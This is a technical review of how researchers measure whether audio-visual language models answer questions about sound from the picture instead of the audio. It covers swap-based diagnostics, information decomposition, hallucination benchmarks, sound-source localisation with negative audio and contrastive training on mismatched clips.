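Ma and Lin's test, the Factorized Modality Diagnostic, compares the effects of sound and image on the same question. It starts with two real samples that share a question but have different answers. For "Is there a cello sound?", one sample has a cello in both image and sound, and the other has neither. They call the sample whose answer is "yes" the own item and the other one its partner. Combining each image with each audio clip gives four inputs, which they call cells. Two are matched and two are conflict cases.

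For each cell, they give the model the image, the audio and the question, followed by the marker that opens its answer. They then read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The answer margin is

*m* = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no)

A positive margin means the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". At a margin of 4, "yes" is about 55 times as probable as "no", and at 0 the two are equally probable. The margin shows partial influence that the final answer doesn't, such as when a picture makes a correct answer less probable without changing it.

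In the formulas below, the first subscript gives the source of the image and the second gives the source of the audio, with o for own and x for partner. For example, *m*ₒₓ is the margin for the own image with the partner's audio.

Audio effect = ½[(*m*ₒₒ − *m*ₒₓ) + (*m*ₓₒ − *m*ₓₓ)]

Image effect = ½[(*m*ₒₒ − *m*ₓₒ) + (*m*ₒₓ − *m*ₓₓ)]

The audio effect is the average change in the margin when we swap the audio, once with each image in place. The image effect does the same for the image. These are the main effects of a standard two-by-two experiment. The interaction, ψ (psi), measures how much the effect of one stream depends on the other:

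ψ = ½(*m*ₒₒ − *m*ₒₓ − *m*ₓₒ + *m*ₓₓ)

Finally, the Shortcut Index is the image's share of the two main effects:

Shortcut Index = |image effect| / (|audio effect| + |image effect|)

The ideal index is 0 for a question about the sound and 1 for a question about the picture. An index of one half means that image and audio have equal influence.

Suppose the margins are 4 for the own image and audio, 0 for the own image with the partner's audio, 1 for the partner's image with the own audio, and −3 for the partner's image and audio. Then

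Audio effect = ½[(4 − 0) + (1 − (−3))] = 4

Image effect = ½[(4 − 1) + (0 − (−3))] = 3

ψ = ½(4 − 0 − 1 − 3) = 0

Shortcut Index = 3 / (4 + 3) ≈ 0.43

This model answers both original samples correctly and with high confidence, so an ordinary test would not reveal a problem. But the image influences its answers three quarters as much as the audio does. When the image shows the cello and the audio comes from the partner sample, the model favors neither answer, although the correct one is "no".

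Because the interaction is zero, each margin is the average of all four, 0.5, plus an audio term and an image term. Own audio adds 2 and the partner's audio subtracts 2, while own image adds 1.5 and the partner's image subtracts 1.5. The 0.5 is a general leaning toward "yes" and cancels in both effects, so a model that answers "yes" too readily doesn't get a higher index merely for that.

### What a single swap can miss

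It would take less work to replace the image in one sample and see whether the answer changes. This works in the example above because the image effect is 3 whichever audio is playing. It fails when image and audio interact, as a few invented models show.

| Model | *m*ₒₒ | *m*ₒₓ | *m*ₓₒ | *m*ₓₓ | Audio effect | Image effect | ψ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the audio | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
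| "Yes" if either stream has a cello | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0.5 |
| "Yes" if the streams match | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | undefined |
| Always "yes" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

For the model that answers "yes" if there is a cello in either stream, replacing the own sample's image leaves the margin at 4, because the sound of the cello is already enough for a "yes". With the partner's audio, which has no cello, the image of a cello moves the margin from −4 to 4. This is a video-driven audio hallucination. A test that swapped only the own sample's image would miss it, and the model would appear to ignore the image.

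The model that checks for a match makes the opposite mistake. Replacing the own sample's audio correctly changes its output from "yes" to "no", so a single audio swap suggests that the model uses the recording. The full grid shows that it also outputs "yes" for the partner's sample, which contains no cello.

Averaging can also hide an effect, because the image effect is zero if the image raises the margin with one audio clip and lowers it by the same amount with the other. The invariance condition applies to each audio clip separately, so Ma and Lin also report the image effect for each one. They compare the interaction across seven combinations of model and prompt from the pilot study described below. It ranged from −0.05 to −0.56, and a negative interaction is what a model would produce if it answered "yes" whenever either stream supported that answer. In all seven combinations the interaction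 was smaller in magnitude than both main effects, so swapping a stream moved the average margin in the same direction whatever the other stream contained.

The index measures the relative influence of sound and image, not how well the model performs, so it is informative only alongside the effects themselves. A model with an audio effect of 0.01 and no image effect would have an index of 0 and still be useless. The same is true of a model that reliably gave the wrong answer about the sound, because the formula ignores the sign of the effects.

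### The pilot results

Ma and Lin ran a pilot study on MUSIC-AVQA, a dataset of questions about videos of musical performances. They drew two pairs of samples for each of 65 questions about the sound. They tested MiniCPM-o 2.6 and a family of models based on Qwen2.5-Omni. That family includes HumanOmniV2, which its developers trained first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, and two versions that Ma and Lin trained on example answers themselves. The full prompt asks for careful reasoning in a fixed format, and the neutral prompt omits those instructions.

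| Model | Prompt | Audio effect | Image effect | Shortcut Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Full | 1.64 | 1.68 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Neutral | 1.89 | 1.27 | 0.42 |
| HumanOmniV2 | Full | 1.59 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| HumanOmniV2 | Neutral | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Ma and Lin's earlier version | Full | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Ma and Lin's earlier version | Neutral | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Ma and Lin's later version | Full | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
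| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Neutral | 1.57 | 1.88 | 0.55 |

The ideal value is 0, and every index lies between 0.42 and 0.57. On questions about the sound, the image had about as much influence as the audio. The extra training behind HumanOmniV2 made no clear difference to this shortcut, which was already present in Qwen2.5-Omni. With the full prompt, HumanOmniV2's index was 0.02 higher than Qwen2.5-Omni's (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.06).

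The written answers were consistent with the margins. Ma and Lin's later version followed the audio in 43.1% of the conflict cases when it wrote out its reasoning and answered freely.

An index close to one half needs checking, because even if neither stream had any real effect, random fluctuations in the margins would make the two measured effects about equally large on average. Ma and Lin therefore randomly reassigned the clips to questions 1,000 times, so that the media were unrelated to the answers. The effects in the shuffled data centred on zero, and those in the original data were larger than chance would explain (*p* < 0.001).

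Another worry is that the method might give an index of one half for any model and any question. Ma and Lin tested this with 27 questions about the picture, for which the ideal index is 1. The index was 0.75 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.72 for HumanOmniV2 and 0.80 for MiniCPM-o 2.6, so it does change with the question.

In this check, Qwen2.5-Omni's image effect was 5.01 on questions about the picture, about three times its value on questions about the sound. Its audio effect was almost the same on both, at 1.57 and 1.64. The model seems to use the picture more when the question is about it, but not to use the sound any less when the sound is irrelevant. The two sets contain different questions and clips, so the comparison is only suggestive.

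The value of one half also depends on the dataset, so an index from one dataset should not be treated as a model's general score. On AVQA, a dataset about everyday sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni had an index of 0.29 and HumanOmniV2 0.30. The image effects were still clearly above zero, at 0.95 and 1.00, but the audio effects were much larger than on the music clips, at 2.91 and 3.38. One plausible reason is that a barking dog is easier to identify by ear than one instrument in an ensemble.

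Small values of the index also need careful interpretation. Ma and Lin compute the index separately for each question and then average, and because the formula uses absolute values, positive and negative image effects do not cancel. After they trained a model on grids of the same kind, its average image effect was 0.07, but its index was 0.19. Some of the remaining index may be noise, and some may come from real effects that are positive for some questions and negative for others.

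### Measuring information

Another approach measures how much information each stream provides about the model's answer. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It can be computed for both streams together, but the total does not separate the information they share from the information only one of them contains. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) describes a method for separating them, partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010.

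The method splits the total into four non-negative parts, which *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) defines for any two sources. Redundant information is available from either source. Unique information, one part for each source, is available from that source but not the other. Synergistic information is available only from both together. A model that outputs "yes" exactly when sound and picture match is an example of synergy. If half of the clips match and the instruments are equally common, neither stream alone helps predict the answer, but together they determine it.

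Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, apply this to audio-visual language models. They hold the question *T* fixed and decompose the information that video *V* and audio *A* provide about the model's answer *Y*:

*I*(*Y*; *V*, *A* | *T*) = unique video + unique audio + redundant + synergistic

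To separate the parts, the method looks for the least information that the two streams could jointly provide, given how each one relates to the answer on its own. Call this minimum *M*. With the question held fixed throughout, the parts follow by subtraction:

Synergistic = *I*(*Y*; *V*, *A*) − *M*

Unique audio = *M* − *I*(*Y*; *V*)

Unique video = *M* − *I*(*Y*; *A*)

Redundant = *I*(*Y*; *V*) − unique video

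These definitions could not detect a shortcut if they were applied only to matched clips. When every clip shows the instrument that is heard, a model that uses only the audio and one that uses only the picture give the same answers. The decomposition depends only on how often each combination of video, audio and answer occurs, so it is the same for both models, and all of the information counts as redundant.

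Fang and colleagues get around this by intervening. They replace the model's internal representation of one stream with random numbers that have the same average and spread, then record how the model answers from the other stream. They used 1,800 music questions of each type, also from MUSIC-AVQA. The results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni were as follows:

| Questions about | Unique video | Unique audio | Synergistic | Accuracy | Accuracy without audio |
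|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sound | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| The picture | 1.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Both | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

On questions about the sound, video accounts for 51% of the unique information in this model, 48% in VITA-1.5, which is from another family, and 43% in the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni. These shares are calculated quite differently from the Shortcut Index, but they fall in much the same range as Ma and Lin's results. Both groups used MUSIC-AVQA and Qwen2.5-Omni, so the agreement is stronger evidence that the measurements are reliable than that the result is general.

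The decomposition also covers questions about both streams, which Ma and Lin's index leaves out. Answering "Is the violin playing the higher pitch?" requires connecting an instrument on screen with a part of the music, so synergy should be high. Measured synergy was only 0.32, well below the unique information from video, and removing the audio lowered accuracy by just four percentage points. The models apparently answered many of these questions without combining the streams.

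Redundant information was almost zero for every model and type of question, never more than 0.005. This is hard to interpret, because picture and sound in a music video often support the same answer. The redundant part is what remains after the subtractions, so errors in the other estimates would affect it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a stream with random numbers only approximates how a model would behave without it, and that this may bias the estimates of unique information.

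They also describe their measure as statistical, not causal. The random numbers, like other corrupted inputs, do not contradict the remaining stream, so the estimates cannot show which stream the model would follow if the two conflicted. The four-cell test creates that conflict, which makes it more direct for questions about a single stream. The decomposition can also measure how much a question requires both streams together, which the index cannot.

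### How far the diagnostic reaches

Ma and Lin's test pairs an audio clip with a single still image. It can measure whether a visible cello affects the answer to a question about cello sound, but not whether the model links a sound to a movement. A model that relies on the motion of a bow would get no motion from a still image, so its index could be lower than with full video. For the same reason, the test can't cover questions about timing.

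The test questions also have only two possible answers, "yes" and "no", which makes the margin easy to calculate. But a description of a soundtrack can mention one real sound, leave out another and invent a third, and a single number for the preference between two words doesn't capture this mix.

Reasoning complicates the measurement further. Ma and Lin mostly measured the margin before the model had written anything. In a separate measurement, they had the later of their own versions write its reasoning for the own sample, then kept that text fixed while they changed the image and audio. The index was 0.61, but they found that once a model had written its reasoning, the margin depended far more on the text than on the media. If a model saw a cello and therefore wrote that it could hear one, swapping the image afterwards will not remove the picture's influence from the text. The conflict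 cases that a model answers freely from the start avoid this problem, although they record only the final choice.

Requiring two samples with the same question and different answers excludes most of the available data. Of the 2,521 candidate questions in MUSIC-AVQA, 387 had at least two clips with each answer. In AVQA, 104 of 846 remained. Short, generic questions are the most likely to recur across clips, so the results may not carry over to questions about the details of a particular scene.

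Even for the remaining questions, the test uses only a few replacement images, while the invariance condition covers every possible image. A large image effect therefore shows that a model violates the condition, but a small effect doesn't show that the model satisfies it, because an untested image might still change the answer.

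## What swapped, silenced, shifted and corrupted inputs reveal

Ma and Lin's test needs pairs of samples that share a question but have different answers. In most tests, researchers simply change one stream of an ordinary video, ask a question, and compare the model's score with its score on the unaltered video. A lower score means different things depending on how they changed the stream.

| Change | What it can test | Sound and picture afterwards |
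|---|---|---|
| Swap in the sound of another video | Which stream the answer follows | They contradict each other |
| Silence the soundtrack | Whether the model reports sounds that are absent | The picture suggests a sound, but there is none |
| Shift the soundtrack in time | Whether the model compares the timing of the two | They agree in content but not in timing |
| Add noise, blur or masking | How much the answer depends on the damaged stream | One is weaker, but they do not contradict each other |

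The effect of silence depends on the question. If the question is which instrument is playing, a silent track contains no evidence against the cello on screen. But if the question is whether there is any sound at all, the correct answer is no, even though the picture suggests yes.

### Thud and the default answer

Wen and colleagues combine the first three changes in a test called Thud. Their videos show people slipping, crashing and breaking things, so the picture strongly suggests a particular sound. They mute each soundtrack, replace it with one from another video, or shift it by about two seconds, making one copy with the sound early and one with it late.

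The test depends on accurate labels, so Wen and colleagues checked the timing of each event. Google's Gemini estimated when the visible event and its sound occurred. GPT and Claude then had to place the visible event within 0.8 seconds of Gemini's estimate, and a person had to confirm the timing of the sound to within 0.5 seconds. The team also discarded swaps in which the new soundtrack was obviously unrelated to the scene or too similar to the old one.

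The models answered in their own words, and GPT-5.4 sorted the answers into categories. This table gives the percentage correct on unaltered and altered clips:

| Model | Presence of sound: original | Muted | Match: original | Swapped | Timing: original | Shifted | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100.0 | 13.4 | 93.6 | 18.3 | 54.9 | 46.5 | 56.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 100.0 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 4.9 | 83.8 | 13.7 | 80.7 |
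| Nemotron-3-Omni | 66.2 | 4.2 | 88.7 | 19.9 | 35.9 | 26.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 95.1 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 37.3 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 77.3 |
| Ming-Omni-2.0 | 95.7 | 54.9 | 90.1 | 15.5 | 54.2 | 20.1 | 49.8 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99.3 | 2.1 | 89.4 | 15.3 | 73.9 | 9.9 | 78.4 |

Gemini was right about every clip with its original sound, but it recognised silence in only 13.4% of the muted ones. Qwen3-Omni had a wider gap on timing, scoring 100.0% on unaltered clips and 1.4% on shifted ones.

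A model that answers "synchronised" every time is right about every original clip and wrong about every shifted copy, even if it never compares sound and picture. Qwen3-Omni gave that answer for 98% of the shifted clips, so its perfect score on the originals is no evidence that it can judge timing.

GPT-5.5 gave a convincing answer about whether sound and picture matched without receiving any sound. Wen and colleagues left it out of the table because their interface passed it only the frames of a video. For a clip whose sound was 2.39 seconds late, it still answered that the two were synchronised, described the impact lining up with the fall, and put any error below about 0.2 seconds.

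Varying the size of the shift is one way to tell a model that judges timing poorly from one that gives a default answer. A model that compares the streams should detect large shifts more easily than small ones. On a separate set of clips, Gemini followed this pattern, while Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o failed at every size of shift.

### False alarms and misleading gaps

A model can also default to reporting that clips are out of sync. If it did this for every clip, it would detect every shift and be useless, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate on unaltered clips. Nemotron-3-Omni judged timing correctly in only 35.9% of unaltered clips, a false-alarm rate of 64.1%.

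The scores on unaltered clips also let us calculate what a model would score on shifted clips if its answers were unrelated to the sound. If it answers "synchronised" for a fraction *p* of all clips, it will be right on a fraction *p* of the unaltered ones. Judging by the scores, a shifted clip counts as correct only if the model also gets the direction right. The model will answer "early" or "late" on a fraction 1 − *p* of the shifted clips, and half of those answers will be right because the two kinds of shift are equally common, so its expected score on shifted clips is (1 − *p*)/2.

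This gives 32.1% for Nemotron-3-Omni, which scored 26.8%, and 22.9% for Ming-Omni-2.0, which scored 20.1%. Neither result suggests that the model used the timing of the sound. Gemini would get 22.6% but scored 46.5%, so it is clearly sensitive to timing, although it also raised false alarms on nearly half of the unaltered clips.

Wen and colleagues summarise each model by its average gap, the mean drop in score from original to altered clips across the three tests. They read a large gap as reliance on shortcuts. But a small gap can mean that the model did badly on the original clips, since a model that got everything wrong would have a gap of zero. Nemotron-3-Omni has the smallest gap in the table, partly because it scored only 35.9% on the original clips and could not fall very far. Averaged over the three kinds of altered clip, it was right 17.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% for Gemini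 and 30.2% for Ming-Omni-2.0.

### What counts as a correct description

The prompts and grading rules also affect the scores. For muted clips, the prompt was "Describe the audio you hear in this video", which implies that there is some. A model that has learned to accept a question's premise might invent a sound because of the prompt as well as the picture. The grading rules treat an unclear answer as "synchronised", so a model that only described the picture would probably also fail.

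For swapped clips, the models had to describe what they saw and heard, and an answer counted as correct if it indicated that the two did not belong together. One swap paired a demonstration of optical diffraction with a voice explaining how to use a centrifuge. A model that described both accurately but did not mention the mismatch would be marked wrong. MiniCPM-o 4.5's score of 4.9% therefore means that it rarely pointed out a mismatch, not necessarily that it misheard 95% of the soundtracks.

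Qwen3-Omni scores highest on swapped clips, at 37.3%, but lowest on the original versions, at 75.4%. Some of its lead may come from giving the same answer whatever the soundtrack, although Wen and colleagues describe false reports of a mismatch as rare. They also report that every model described sounds in more than 63% of the muted clips. This conflicts with Ming-Omni-2.0's score of 54.9% for recognising silence, so that model's apparent advantage needs checking.

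The most extreme results provide the strongest evidence. Four of the six models recognised silence in fewer than 14% of the muted clips, though they usually described a sound when there was one. A few unclear answers are unlikely to explain such a low rate. Doing well on one of the three tests is also a poor predictor of doing well on the others, since Wen and colleagues found that training on shifted clips barely improved results on muted and swapped ones.

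### Questions with a yes or no answer

Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of grading free-form descriptions. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,302 such questions and 1,106 reference captions for 2,136 videos. Of these videos, 1,106 keep their own soundtrack and 1,030 have the soundtrack of another video.

The questions came from videos that already had captions written by people. A program listed the visible objects, and ChatGPT sorted the contents of each video into things both seen and heard, things seen but silent, and things heard off screen. A set of rules turned these lists into questions, and people checked both the sorting and the questions.

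| Task | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Video-driven audio hallucination | Is the dog making sound in the audio? | 2,290 questions |
| Audio-driven video hallucination | Is the chirping bird visible in the video? | 1,136 questions |
| Audio-visual matching | Do the sound and picture belong together? | 1,876 questions |
| Captioning | Describe what you see and hear. | 1,106 captions |

Exactly half of the questions in each yes-or-no task have the answer "yes", so giving the same answer every time scores 50%. Kim and colleagues tested six models and reported how often each answered "yes". Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to every question about the sound and scored 50.2%. ImageBind-LLM answered "yes" 99.3% of the time and scored 50.0%. PandaGPT had the highest accuracy, 61.3%, with 75.5% "yes" answers. Accuracy alone would have made Video-LLaMA look like a model that used the sound but often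 misidentified it, when it gave the same answer whatever was on the track.

Newer models do much better. *WeMM-Video* (2026) reports overall accuracy on the three yes-or-no tasks as 74.5% for Qwen3-Omni, 79.2% for MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 80.0% for its own 9-billion-parameter model. These figures combine three quite different tasks, so we cannot tell from them how many of the remaining errors are invented sounds.

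Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5 are among the models that did badly on Thud. The form of the question probably explains much of the difference. "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" directs the model to the soundtrack and makes "no" an ordinary answer, whereas a request to describe the audio does neither. About half of the AVHBench videos also keep their original sound. Neither 79.2% nor 4.9% measures how often MiniCPM-o 4.5 listens correctly in general.

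### Blur, noise and real clips with silent objects

*The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) introduces CMM, a benchmark of 1,200 samples in six categories. For the visual-dominance category, the team searched real recordings for objects that are visible but make no sound. In the audio-dominance category, something is audible but not visible. These clips needed no editing, so splicing artefacts cannot explain a failure.

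Each sample comes with one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". Leng and colleagues report the accuracy on each separately, calling the first perception accuracy and the second hallucination resistance. If a model's answers have nothing to do with the clip, the two must add up to about 100%, because any rise in "yes" answers helps with one and hurts the other by the same amount. The table adds that sum to their results for visual dominance:

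| Model | Perception accuracy | Hallucination resistance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingGPT | 99.5% | 1.0% | 100.5% |
| Reka-core | 35.6% | 69.4% | 105.0% |
| FAVOR | 89.0% | 21.5% | 110.5% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 79.0% | 36.5% | 115.5% |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 82.5% | 34.0% | 116.5% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 62.0% | 75.5% | 137.5% |

GroundingGPT answered "yes" to nearly everything. Reka-core had the second-highest hallucination resistance in the table, but mostly because it tended to answer "no", and it missed almost two thirds of the sounds that were present. VideoLLaMA2 had the highest combined score, although both Gemini models had higher perception accuracy.

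When a sound suggested an object that was not visible, Gemini-1.5-flash correctly answered "no" 86.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% when a visible object suggested a sound that was not there. The models tested date from 2024, so this imbalance now matters more than their exact scores.

Leng and colleagues looked for the cause by corrupting inputs in case studies of single videos. In one, a man plans a woodworking project with a hammer in view, while the soundtrack contains only his voice and birdsong. The model wrongly reported the sound of hammering. As the researchers blurred the picture, that answer became less probable and the correct answer, "no", became more probable. Adding noise to the sound had a similar effect on a clip in which thunder led the model to wrongly report visible lightning.

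Blur does not always help. A third video shows someone moving a miniature skateboard with shoes on their fingers, and the model was asked whether there were shoes on feet. More blur led to more wrong "yes" answers, presumably because the model fell back on the assumption that shoes are worn on feet. Together, the cases show that the answers depended on the damaged stream, but that damaging it may lead the model to guess from the text of the question instead of using the other stream. Each case is a single video, so the cases illustrate the mechanism but do not show how common it is.

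For three open models on the benchmark, Leng and colleagues compared errors with how often the objects or events in question appeared together in captions. Hallucinated answers tended to involve pairs that appeared together more often. This is consistent with the models having learned these expectations in training, but it is only a correlation, and the captions are a stand-in for everything the models had seen.

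### Adding or removing a whole stream

Noise and blur weaken a stream by degrees. A more drastic test removes the stream that the question is not about.

Kim and colleagues found that most of the models they tested improved when they removed the input, sound or picture, that the question was not about. Video-LLaMA's accuracy on questions about the sound rose from 50.2% to 58.4% without the picture, and OneLLM's accuracy on questions about the picture rose from 53.7% to 76.5% without the sound. *AVI-Bench* tested later models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also found that most of them did better on hallucination tasks without the irrelevant input.

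Baid and colleagues also used AVHBench in their frame-count experiment. More frames lowered accuracy on questions about the sound by 2.8 points, and adding the sound raised accuracy on questions about the picture by 15.7 points. They conclude that the picture interferes with the model's use of the sound, but that the model is robust to interference from the sound.

The first half of that conclusion fits the other evidence, but the second half needs more care. Adding sound should make no difference to a question about what is visible, so the rise is a larger departure from invariance than the fall, even though it is in a helpful direction. The model may have been trained less on video without sound, or the sound may contain a clue to the answer. In AVHBench's own example, the visible dog is silent and the audible bird is off screen, so a model could do well on that clip by assuming that any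 audible object is out of view. The two manipulations also differ in size, since one adds frames to an existing picture and the other adds a whole stream.

Selvakumar and colleagues had access to the inside of the model, so they could remove a stream more selectively. They measured attention, which controls how much each part of a language model's input contributes to the next word, while Qwen2.5-Omni described clips. The audio received 40–50% of the attention in the first few layers and almost none after that, while the video's share rose to 20–40% in layers 15 to 30.

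Attention to a stream does not prove that the stream affects the answer, so the researchers also blocked that attention, nine layers at a time. Blocking attention to the audio lowered the quality of the model's descriptions of the sound by only about 10% on matched clips, but by up to about 50% on mismatched ones. The model did use the audio, but it could do nearly as well without it when the picture supported the same description. Blocking the audio on mismatched clips made no difference to the model's descriptions of the picture.

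Removing the audio from matched clips would therefore, on its own, have suggested that the model hardly used sound. Comparing scores on matched and mismatched clips alone would not have shown whether the sound had reached the language model. Here, the two tests together, along with the improvement when the researchers blocked the video, make interference from the picture the most likely explanation.

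### Finding the source of a sound in an image

Default answers are also a problem in sound-source localisation, where a model marks the part of an image that a sound comes from. The usual model compares the sound's embedding with an embedding of each image region and marks the most similar regions.

Common test sets are made of YouTube clips in which one object dominates the frame and makes the sound, so a model can pass by marking the most prominent object. In *Learning from Silence and Noise for Visual Sound Source Localization*, Juanola, Morais and colleagues (2025) therefore also tested models with silence, random noise and sounds whose source is off screen, which they call negative audio. In each case, the model should mark nothing.

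One widely used scoring method cannot detect when a model wrongly locates a sound source for negative audio, because the method always marks a region. It takes the true size of the object, say 5,000 pixels, and marks the 5,000 pixels with the highest similarity, even if every similarity is close to zero. The alternative is a single threshold for all images, set so that every similarity stays below it in three quarters of the images with negative audio.

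Juanola and colleagues also propose a measure of how well a model separates the two kinds of input:

Separability = *Q*₁(matching audio) − *Q*₃(negative audio)

Each image's score is the highest similarity anywhere in it. A quarter of the images with matching audio score below *Q*₁, and a quarter of those with negative audio score above *Q*₃. A negative result means that any threshold strict enough to reject three quarters of the negative audio also rejects more than a quarter of the real sources.

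On the standard YouTube test set, four of the nine models had positive separability. Juanola and colleagues then used a harder set, IS3+, which pairs computer-generated images of several objects with clean recordings of two of them. Only one of the nine had positive separability there, at 0.0717, and that model had the worst score on the YouTube set, −0.2551. The team's own model, trained with silence and noise, scored 0.0971 on the YouTube set and −0.0327 on IS3+. So a good result on images with one prominent object did not carry over to scenes in which the model had to choose between objects.

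A good separability score can also be misleading. A model called FNAC scored −0.0231 on IS3+, better than most, but the average similarity between its embeddings of matching sounds and images was only 0.01. Its two groups of scores overlapped by only a few hundredths because all the scores were close together. Separability, like the Shortcut Index, therefore needs to be used with another measure.

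An earlier comparison, *A Critical Assessment of Visual Sound Source Localization Models Including Negative Audio* (2024), used the same three kinds of negative audio and found that no model was best in all cases. Segmentation models, which have to trace the exact outline of the object making the sound, also have this problem. *Do Audio-Visual Segmentation Models Truly Segment Sounding Objects?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models with silence, background noise and off-screen sounds. The models consistently failed, and tended to outline whatever stood out in the picture regardless of the sound.

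Localisation and segmentation models do not generate text, so a leading prompt or a language model's tendency to agree cannot explain why they mark a silent object. The simplest explanation is that the prominent object was nearly always the sound source in the training and test data.

### When both streams are damaged

In ordinary use, the same conditions often damage both sound and picture. Heavy rain, for example, can blur a camera's view and drown out other sounds. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025) reproduces this by corrupting both streams of four existing datasets at the same time and in related ways. It also tests methods that adapt a model to corrupted inputs during use, and finds serious limitations in them.

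Corrupting the sound and picture tests a model's robustness. The damaged inputs still support the same answer, so a drop in accuracy is poor evidence of a shortcut. A model that relies on the picture might even look robust if the corruption leaves the main object easy to see.

### Other explanations for a failed test

If a model wrongly answers a question about the sound of a swapped clip, it may have taken the answer from the picture. A weak audio encoder or an input unlike anything in the training data could also cause the error and lead to the same score.

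Models may well get questions about sound wrong because they recognize sounds poorly. Kim and colleagues point out that PandaGPT and Video-LLaMA had no audio in their training data. When they trained Video-LLaMA to connect sounds with words, using ordinary recordings and captions, its accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sound rose from 50.2% to 58.1%, before any training on swapped clips. Even LTU, a language model made for audio alone, scored only 67.2% on the same questions without the picture.

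Models also report absent sounds when they are given no video. One category of CMM uses only audio recordings and asks about sounds that often occur in captions, such as barking when the dog only whimpers. Gemini-1.5-pro correctly answered "no" to 14.5% of these questions, less than half its rate on the clips with a misleading picture. The questions differ, so the gap doesn't show that the picture helped, but expectations learned from text or other audio can evidently cause the same kind of error.

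A basic control is therefore to play the swapped soundtrack without the picture. If the model still fails, the test has not shown that the picture was responsible. If it succeeds, the picture is a more likely cause, though the model may also have succeeded because the input was shorter and simpler.

Researchers need a different control to check whether a model is reacting to unfamiliar input. A perfectly silent track may be rare in training data, and a swap can introduce abrupt cuts, a different recording quality or a combination of events that never occurs in real life. To measure the effect of editing, a researcher can replace the sound of one cello recording with that of another. The correct answer to "Which instrument is playing?" is then the same for sound and image, so any drop in accuracy must have a cause other than conflict between them over the answer. Xu and colleagues used a noise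 control for the same purpose on MMAudio, a generator.

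## Mismatched pairs as negative and as positive examples in representation learning

Researchers also train on swapped and shifted soundtracks. In question answering, the label for such a pair can be the answer that is correct for the designated modality. Representation learning, which trains encoders to produce useful embeddings, involves no question, so the label only indicates whether a sound and a picture belong together. Researchers can label a mismatched pair "no", making it a negative example, or "yes", making it a positive one.

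The label on a mismatched pair determines whether the encoders learn to detect the mismatch or to ignore it. Suppose an editor takes a restaurant scene in which a couple are talking and replaces their conversation with a different one, but keeps the music and the clinking glasses. If the new pair is labelled negative, training pushes the embeddings of the picture and the soundtrack apart, so the encoders must pick up a difference, such as lips that don't fit the words. If it is labelled positive, training pulls the two embeddings together, and the encoders learn to ignore which words people say.

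Time-shifted pairs have been used as both negatives and positives. Korbar, Tran and Torresani (2018), in *Cooperative Learning of Audio and Video Models from Self-Supervised Synchronization*, wanted encoders sensitive to timing, so they paired the picture from one part of a video with the sound from another part and labelled the result a negative. Arandjelović and Zisserman shifted the sound by up to a second in their positive pairs because they wanted encoders that recognise objects.

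### The contrastive loss on three clips

Most current methods train on a batch of clips at once and use a contrastive loss. Morgado, Misra and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Robust Audio-Visual Instance Discrimination*, give its usual form. Let **v**ᵢ be the embedding of clip *i*'s picture and **a**ⱼ the embedding of clip *j*'s sound, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product measures similarity and lies between −1 and 1. The model's probability that sound *j* belongs to picture *i* is

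*P*(**a**ⱼ | **v**ᵢ) = exp(**v**ᵢ·**a**ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(**v**ᵢ·**a**ₖ / τ)

and the loss for clip *i* is

loss = −log *P*(**a**ᵢ | **v**ᵢ) − log *P*(**v**ᵢ | **a**ᵢ)

The second term does the same in the other direction, picking the right picture for a given sound. The temperature τ (tau) controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

Suppose a batch contains two violinists and a dog, with these invented similarities:

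| | Sound of violin A | Sound of dog | Sound of violin B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of violin A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Picture of dog | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Picture of violin B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The three matched pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other six cells are mismatched pairs that serve as negatives. With τ = 0.1, the exponentials for the picture of violin A are e⁶ ≈ 403, e¹ ≈ 2.7 and e⁵ ≈ 148. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.727 for its own sound, 0.005 for the dog and 0.268 for violin B. The first term of the loss is −log 0.727 ≈ 0.32. The same calculation on the column for the sound of violin A gives 0.13, so the clip's total loss is about 0.45.

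To reduce the loss, training pulls the picture's embedding toward its own sound with a strength proportional to 1 − 0.727 = 0.273, and pushes it away from every other sound in proportion to that sound's probability. That probability is 0.005 for the dog and 0.268 for violin B, so about 98% of the push moves a picture of a violin away from violin music.

### Negatives from another video and from another moment

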